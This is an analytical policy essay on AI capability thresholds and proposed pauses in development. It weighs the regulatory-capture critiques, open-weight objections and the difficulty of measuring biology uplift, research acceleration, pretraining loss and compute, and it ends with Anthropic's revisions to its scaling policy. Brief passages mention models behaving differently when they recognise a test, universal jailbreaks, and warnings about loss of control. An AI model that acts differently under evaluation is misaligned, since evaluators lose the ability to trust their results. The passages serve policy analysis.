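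An immediate pause thus still requires someone to define dangerous abilities, but it changes what happens while people argue about the definition. Under a company trigger, the company can usually continue after an unclear result, unless it chooses to be cautious. Under the bill, a company can't proceed until the department approves, so an unclear result could keep it waiting. People who fear missed warnings will like that arrangement, while those who fear false alarms will object that the regulator can stop work without showing that a model is dangerous.

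### Slotkin's pause and joint committee

In December 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The pause on chip sales responds to the worry that Chinese companies might catch up while American ones are stopped.

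Slotkin (2026) also proposed a committee on AI with members from both parties and both chambers of Congress, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Slotkin called it "the first step" towards real guardrails and wanted it to have full power to pass laws and oversee the industry. The atomic energy committee was unusually strong because it could send bills to both chambers, although Congress still had to pass them. Neither party could hold more than five of the nine seats from each chamber. A similar committee would be a more neutral body to design a slowdown than a single senator or chief executive. It wouldn't necessarily be independent of the industry, since the atomic energy committee became one of nuclear power's main champions in Congress.

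### What would end the pause?

Advocates of stopping now differ widely on when a halt should end. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to an earlier Sanders bill, cites both the 2023 letter, which called for a halt of at least six months, and the later superintelligence statement, which called for one until there is scientific consensus and public support. The U.S. Senate draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would instead halt construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. Those who favour retroactive commitments would wait for safety researchers to agree on protections, but researchers who disagree about the danger may never reach that agreement.

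Supporters of a pause can reply that stopping first would improve the negotiations. While a company is free to continue, it gains from every month of argument about thresholds. Once it has stopped, it has good reason to help write the conditions for resuming. This is plausible, though the company would also have reason to lobby for conditions that are easy to meet.

The Sanders-Casar bill defines the end of its pause more clearly than most of these proposals do, but that end depends on the government's progress in setting up a department. A president could end the pause by filling the posts quickly and issuing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving the posts empty. Neither would require anyone to show that AI had become safer.

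## The case that thresholds serve a faction

Even if the law defines the dangerous abilities exactly, a president who can end a pause by filling posts quickly has political power over it. Some critics think every trigger gives someone similar power, because somebody has to choose which abilities count, how strict the level is and who must comply. They suspect that the leading AI companies would choose rules that burden their challengers, that the shared beliefs of the people writing the thresholds would decide which dangers count, that the companies' warnings are a form of advertising, and that any government would use a power to slow AI for its own ends. These charges are often made together, but they depend on different evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

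### Who pays for a threshold

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or some firms in it, shapes rules for its own advantage. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes his charge that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". By August 2026, Sacks was warning of "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

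Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, offered a precedent in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could fly between American states, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. This is a good example for the critics because the rules protected established airlines without naming them, by requiring newcomers to get permission that the board kept refusing.

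Sacks's economic argument is about fixed costs. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports Sacks's reply that big labs can absorb such costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that the scheme would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August, but a quarter of the revenue of a startup that brings in $20 million.

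An exemption can remove most of this burden. In an August post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. He cited California's SB 53, which he said exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. With that exemption, no company would pay more than 1 percent of its revenue for the $5 million audit. The law's exemption is slightly narrower than Amodei said, because a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents, though it doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

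The level of the threshold matters as much as the exemption. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks also attacked a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of the compute associated with leading models. On chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rent for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many startups could afford. A run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion, which very few could. Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25, without an exemption for small firms, would reach well beyond the leading companies.

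A company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones people can download and alter. If a startup's model can guide a beginner through making a weapon, a rule that exempts the startup misses the danger that justified the rule. Whoever writes a trigger therefore has to choose between treating equal dangers equally and sparing small firms the cost, and neither choice is neutral.

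The charge of capture is weakest against a trigger that slows only the most capable models. Amodei argued that such a rule "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs" because challengers could keep improving. Erickson's own estimates support this argument. They put open models about four months behind the best closed ones, and Erickson expects the gap to close unless Washington keeps it open. Limiting only the leaders would close it sooner. But once the challengers caught up, they would face the same limit, and companies would compete more on brand and existing customers, where the leaders are strong.

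### The open-weight objection

Developers who publish their models' weights have a stronger complaint, because a trigger that requires reliable safeguards may forbid publication altogether. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters of open models see the developer's loss of control as the point of releasing the weights, since no single company can then decide who uses a model or how.

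Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made a careful version of the case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that publishing a model's weights helps outsiders study it and spreads the power to decide how models should behave. They accepted that publication also creates risks, but asked critics to measure marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They found existing research too incomplete to establish how large that added danger was.

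Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the finding may no longer hold, but the objection still applies to the choice of baseline. If a threshold counts only the danger a model adds, a developer may publish any model that is no more dangerous than those already available. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed as well as frontier models. With Kimi K3 in the baseline, an American company could publish a very capable model.

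Each release raises the baseline for judging the next, so a series of small steps could take everyone past the level they meant to avoid. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve company policies, describes a similar danger. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken together. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but may forbid one developer from publishing a model as capable as one that anyone can already download from another.

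### Sacks's dare

Amodei called for pacing, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Late on September 12, 2026, Sacks challenged their companies to prove they meant it by going ahead without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone could conclude that they were again seeking regulatory capture, or that their appeal was "an election-season psyop" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He also told them to stop seeking both an antitrust exception "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

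This is a reasonable demand to make of people who say they are frightened of their own product. But a refusal would be poor evidence of capture. A company that only wants to hold back its rivals would refuse, but so may one that sincerely fears AI, because if it slowed down alone it would lose its lead while its rivals went on building the same technology. Sacks also opposed the legal protection that might let the companies slow down together, although he may be right that they would abuse it.

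Voluntary sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. VandeHei and Allen add that the company had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Sacks nevertheless called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". His position was partly consistent, since Amodei was again asking for legislation and six weeks is a modest delay. But Sacks had never specified how much slowing would satisfy him, so nobody could tell whether the companies had met his challenge.

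Erickson's alternative, product liability, has one clear advantage over audits because, as he points out, its cost grows with the harm a product does, while an audit costs a startup about as much as it costs a large company. But courts award damages after the harm has happened, and a catastrophe could cost more than the responsible company owns. Liability is therefore a better replacement for rules about ordinary accidents than for a trigger meant to prevent a disaster.

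### One circle of authors

Critics suspect ideological motives as well as commercial ones. In March 2026, Sacks suggested that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). If so, the problem is harder to fix, because sincere authors who share the same beliefs about which dangers matter can still write a partisan rule.

Erickson's column traces some of the connections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety groups, directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. Sacks described METR as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The column's details should be read with some caution, because Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of it. For example, it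 says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Tallinn did. But the people who developed if-then commitments are a small and closely connected group. Karnofsky, besides his family tie to Anthropic, came from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder was Moskovitz.

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, President Trump said the people warning that "AI is going to kill us all" were the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces the 12 years to a 2018 UN report on when warming might pass 1.5 degrees Celsius. That report did not predict everyone's death, and today's AI safety advocates did not write it. The remark should still worry supporters of AI capability thresholds, because Trump treated the climate warning as one side's scare story even though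 the 1.5-degree threshold was an exact number that governments had agreed on.

Some scholars who want more regulation of AI companies also object to which dangers get attention. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the risks of language models, responded to the 2023 pause letter in a joint statement. They argued that it focused on imagined future systems and neglected what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems and to answer for the results.

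Part of their worry is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public concern, but weaker evidence about legislators' time and donors' money, which are more limited.

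The charge that a trigger reflects its authors' priorities still stands. An evaluator can show that a model gives useful weapons advice, but not that weapons advice deserves a threshold and biased hiring software doesn't. This doesn't make the weapons threshold wrong or tie it to either party. Critics of the catastrophe warnings include both Trump and scholars who would regulate the companies much more heavily than he would.

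### Warnings as advertising

Anthropic's critics can point to the timing of its actions in June 2026. On June 1, the company filed confidential papers for a public share sale, a week after completing a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. On June 4, it said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. On June 9, it released two new models. Anthropic had supported its warning by disclosing, for example, that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its systems. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) sets out this sequence and argues that the same figures can alarm a regulator and impress an investor.

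The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic was making "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead. Altman had earlier dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", though by September he was endorsing Amodei's call.

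The timing is decent evidence that Anthropic didn't expect the warning to do great harm to its share sale, but it isn't good evidence that the sale was the reason for the warning. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic had shares to sell. The investor Gavin Baker, on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, made nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business difficult for the whole industry. A warning could hurt the industry and still help the company that seems most responsible, but critics who believe this need to show that the help outweighs the harm. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale beyond 2026 and gave safety work as the reason. That delay has a cost, although OpenAI may also have had other reasons for it.

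A company that wanted only publicity would do best with a vague threshold, which would make it look careful and leave it free to continue. The critics' evidence of vagueness is stronger than their evidence from the dates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Companies may have honest reasons for this vagueness, since they don't know what they will find, but such wording commits them to very little.

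Sacks has interests as well. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that he is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies. Neither this nor Amodei's stake in Anthropic refutes what they argue, whether Sacks's point about fixed costs, which anyone can check with arithmetic, or Amodei's arguments about weapons. A speaker's interest matters more when listeners can't check a claim themselves. If a company reports that an unreleased model is above or below a threshold, and nobody else can examine the model, outsiders have good reason to discount the report.

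### Power for whoever governs

Trump also told the UN that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Amodei and Altman were about to ask the UN for oversight. Sacks had made a domestic version of the argument in August, writing that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize". On this view, a power to stop dangerous models will eventually be used to reward friends and punish enemies.

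Trump's own administration has supplied some of the best evidence for this fear. Early in 2026, the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defense secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign rivals. According to Fudan University, Anthropic sued, saying the restriction would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

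The dispute also weakens the case against triggers, because the government needed no capability threshold to act against Anthropic. A narrow trigger might restrain officials if it replaced some of their existing discretion. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), Amodei's June proposal would have limited the power to block a model to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It also included safeguards against political favouritism. Even so, an official could help a friendly company by ruling that its model falls just below the threshold, which is harder to detect than an open ban.

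Agreeing in advance eases such fears only if legislators can't guess who will be in office when a trigger fires. In the autumn of 2026, they could make a fair guess. Amodei had warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he was right about the timing, Trump's appointees would probably be the first to apply any new trigger, and Democrats who voted for it would be giving them that power. A Democrat who thought the danger was ten years away could worry less about Trump, but would also have less reason to vote for the trigger now.

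## Whether a crossing can be measured clearly enough to settle a dispute

Even if legislators of both parties trust a trigger, the people who wrote it, and the officials who will apply it, the hardest moment comes later, when somebody announces that a model has crossed the threshold and that work must slow. Everyone who stands to lose from a slowdown then has a reason to dispute the measurement. The trigger can settle the dispute only if people who dislike the result can check it and if what they check is closely connected to the danger. The main candidates for the measurement are tests of how much a model helps with biological weapons, measures of how far AI has automated AI research, and counts of training computation.

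### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic wrote its biology threshold in advance and wanted to follow it, but still couldn't tell whether a model had crossed it. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than its earlier models had needed. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how staff had prepared these safeguards because they expected more capable models. Filters screened prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

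Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. Its policy required them for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company couldn't yet show was far enough below it. Anthropic called the safeguards a precaution and kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the underlying problem a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it conceded that its own uncertainty weakened the case.

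Acting when a crossing can't be ruled out works tolerably well if the response is a filter. Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 reasonable and didn't need anyone else's agreement. If the response were an industry-wide pause, the same caution would place a large burden on rivals because one company couldn't rule out a crossing. Skeptics, who find a trigger worthwhile only if it produces few false alarms, would have little reason to agree.

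### What a real laboratory trial found

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial split 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

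Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that doesn't cause disease. They received goals and a list of available materials, some irrelevant, but no instructions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

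The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI achieved this (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

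Other results leaned towards AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned pooled analysis, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

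Doubters can fairly call this a failed prediction, since experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to succeed. Worried readers can point to the 21 steps and the upper end of the interval.

Whether such a result should fire a trigger depends on the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the success rate. This trial would not have fired a trigger that requires a trial to show a doubling, but it would have fired one that goes off unless a trial rules out a doubling. The same nine successes can therefore lead to opposite outcomes, and people who agree only on the threshold have not settled the most important question, which is who bears the burden of proof.

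If the threshold had been higher, such as a fivefold increase, the trial would have given a fairly clear answer for these models and tasks, because the upper ends of both intervals are near 2.6. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends this kind of test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and claim safety only if the evidence places the effect within that bound. Critics could still object that the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, or that people with more practice at using AI would have done better.

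### Why a larger trial is hard to run

The obvious remedy is to recruit more people. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and using 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, n is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. A trial that size would need more than five times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited and, on their schedule, about 134,000 hours of laboratory work.

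*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so it calls for statistical power of at least 95 percent. That raises the required sample size to about 715 per group.

A trial needs more people when success is rare. Detecting a doubling in the success rate from 20 to 40 percent takes about 80 people per group, while detecting one from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300. Hong and colleagues thought 150 people would be enough because they had planned for roughly the higher rates. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, they calculated that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a smaller pilot study, warned that such studies will most likely be too small to have much statistical power.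 Making a real weapon is presumably harder than completing the simplified tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, so a more realistic trial would probably need more people.

New models also appear before a trial ends. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during Hong's trial, with the second release coming four days before it ended. The researchers gave the AI group access to both models but did not publish their results until six months later. Anthropic, which had supported an extensive laboratory trial, cited this delay as one reason its own evidence remained ambiguous.

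The delay weakens findings of little help more than findings of substantial help. If a trial shows that an old model helps beginners a great deal, its stronger successors probably do too, so even a slow trial can give good reason to trigger the pre-committed response. A trial that finds little help is weak evidence about next year's model, so it can't reassure anyone for long.

### How much of AI research has AI automated?

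Recursive self-improvement matters most to people who want to pace AI, but companies and researchers measure it in several ways that don't agree. Companies most readily quote the share or amount of code that AI writes. *Notes*, METR's index of informal research updates, refers to Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues there that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents have made individual researchers at the company more than twice as productive.

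A simpler assumption gives a lower estimate of the speedup. If coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, a week's work takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of a week, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.7. The extra code may also not be useful. METR researchers found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in a well-known benchmark.

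A company's overall pace of progress may not settle the dispute either. If progress gets harder as models improve, AI could do a growing share of the work while the pace stays the same. A supporter of a slowdown could then correctly cite AI's growing share of the work, while an opponent could correctly cite the unchanged pace.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR directly estimated how much research had sped up at Anthropic, using unusually wide access to the company's internal data and staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Its main estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

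METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If a trigger were set at a doubling, METR's best estimate would match it exactly, and the plausible range would extend well above and below it. If the rule counted only the acceleration caused by AI, the estimate would fall below the trigger. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

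An opponent can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and used it to cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace has barely changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. Readers who already accept Sacks's description of METR as intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff are unlikely to take the rest on trust. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would at least let suspicious legislators see the data.

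Even people who accept the acceleration dispute its cause. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, points out that the speedup was mainly at OpenAI. Progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this view, METR may have measured the effect of Anthropic adopting the same training methods later, which would not require AI to have done much of the research.

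That explanation is plausible, though METR had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not. The distinction matters because a single change in method would give a company one lasting increase in speed, while AI that helps build its successors could produce further increases. Whether an acceleration shows up can also depend on the measure. In another analysis, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on four measures and found no sign of one on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

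### A number that companies could share

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more precise measure. He wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss on new text is low when it gives a high probability to each piece of text that actually comes next.

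OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right continuation rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

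*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve, so the two rivals have at least started to disclose the same kind of number.

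Loss is useful as a trigger because it changes gradually and companies already record it. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) observes that it has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It is a less reliable guide to what a finished model can do, because it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss might have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

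Kaplan himself objects, among other things, that a limit would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

The cause of the steep recent drop is also unclear. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This fits OpenAI's public description of a model from around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. If that explanation is right, the drop is a poor sign of automated research, though a limit on loss itself would still apply whatever the cause.

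Comparing companies is harder than following one company over time, because models differ in how they divide text into pieces and in the data they learn from, and both affect the score. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Outsiders could test this if they had the code OpenAI tested its models on, but once OpenAI published that code, any company could train on it and lower its loss without building a more capable model.

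### Testing research skill directly

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures something closer to research itself. The model under test receives one of eight open-ended problems, designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. The score depends on how much computation the model needs to match the best human expert who tried the same task.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the experts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of frontier models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the final scores from the same tests have doubled steadily every 14.6 months. People who disagree about whether progress has accelerated could therefore each cite a measure from the same tests that supports their view.

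The benchmark does not test whether models can choose which problem to study, and METR's latest tests suggest that models are weaker where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Models would already have crossed a threshold for designing experiments, but not one for designing useful evaluations.

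### Why compute is easy to count

An inspector can estimate training computation in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of chips by the operations each sustains per second and by the length of the run in seconds. The second starts from the model and uses a common rule of thumb, which allows six operations for each parameter (learned number) for each token (piece of text) the model reads in training. A model with 200 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If a company's chip records and its description of the model give very different totals, the inspector knows to ask more questions. Large training runs also leave traces outside the company, including chip sales and electricity use.

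The connection between computation and danger is weaker, partly because better methods let developers do more with the same amount of computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure this by training small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved benchmark scores as much as using 12 times as much computation, and better model designs improved them as much as using 3.7 times as much. If the gains multiply, developers in 2025 could match a 2019 model with about one forty-fourth of the computation. A compute threshold would have had to fall by nearly half every year to keep representing the same ability.

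The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a millionth of the 10^25 in the Sanders-Casar bill, so the exact figure may not hold for frontier models. But if the threshold never falls, it will miss increasingly capable models. Lowering it every year will bring in smaller companies and reopen the argument about who pays.

Regulators can count the operations used in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, as easily as those used in pretraining, but companies and regulators can disagree about what else to include in the total. A developer may use one model to write practice problems and another to grade the answers, and finished models use further computation whenever they answer a question.

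### What an opponent could check

Compute is the only one of these indicators that a hostile outsider with access to the company's hardware records could verify without trusting the company's judgement. It works well for deciding which models to test closely, but it would be a poor reason to stop work, because an opponent could accept the compute figure and still reasonably deny that it shows any danger.

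An opponent could instead check a biology trial by agreeing to its design before anyone knows the result. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began work, and registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group. A trigger could require both steps and state in advance what happens if the result is unclear. This wouldn't make the trial faster or cheaper, and the quick tests that companies would use in the meantime have their own weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so even an honest evaluator can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

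Automated research is the indicator most closely tied to the case for pacing, and it is also the hardest for opponents to check. They can find plenty to dispute in the published figures, but most of the evidence that might change their minds is inside the companies.

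## How companies changed their thresholds as models approached them

The company that holds most of the evidence about its models usually also controls the rule that the evidence is supposed to trigger. Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Most of the revisions had defensible reasons, and some made the policy stricter. But in February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, which was the part of the policy that mattered most to people who wanted AI to slow down.

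### From the 2023 promise to the first ASL-3 model

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compare the old and new texts of the RSP. They explain that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its protections kept the risk acceptable. It described the nearest levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them later.

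According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment but changed what would trigger it. The first version had required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first described, required ASL-3 safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

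Version 2.0 also stopped specifying tests in advance, because Anthropic's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic would instead have to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. This was stricter in one respect, since the company now had to make a positive case for safety, but an outsider can check a fixed test more easily than an argument.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time Anthropic had models at the level below. Anthropic thought the promise added needless complexity, and replaced it with one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later, it released its first model under ASL-3.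 The old promise would arguably have required it to define its ASL-4 tests by then.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before that release. It changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all other sophisticated insiders.

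Anthropic argued that the weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, though a thief who posted the weights online would also give everyone an unguarded model. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the standard about a week before it had to meet it. The changelog doesn't record whether Anthropic could have met the wider standard, so whether readers see the change as correcting an overbroad footnote or weakening a commitment depends on how much they trust the company.

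### What replaced the pause

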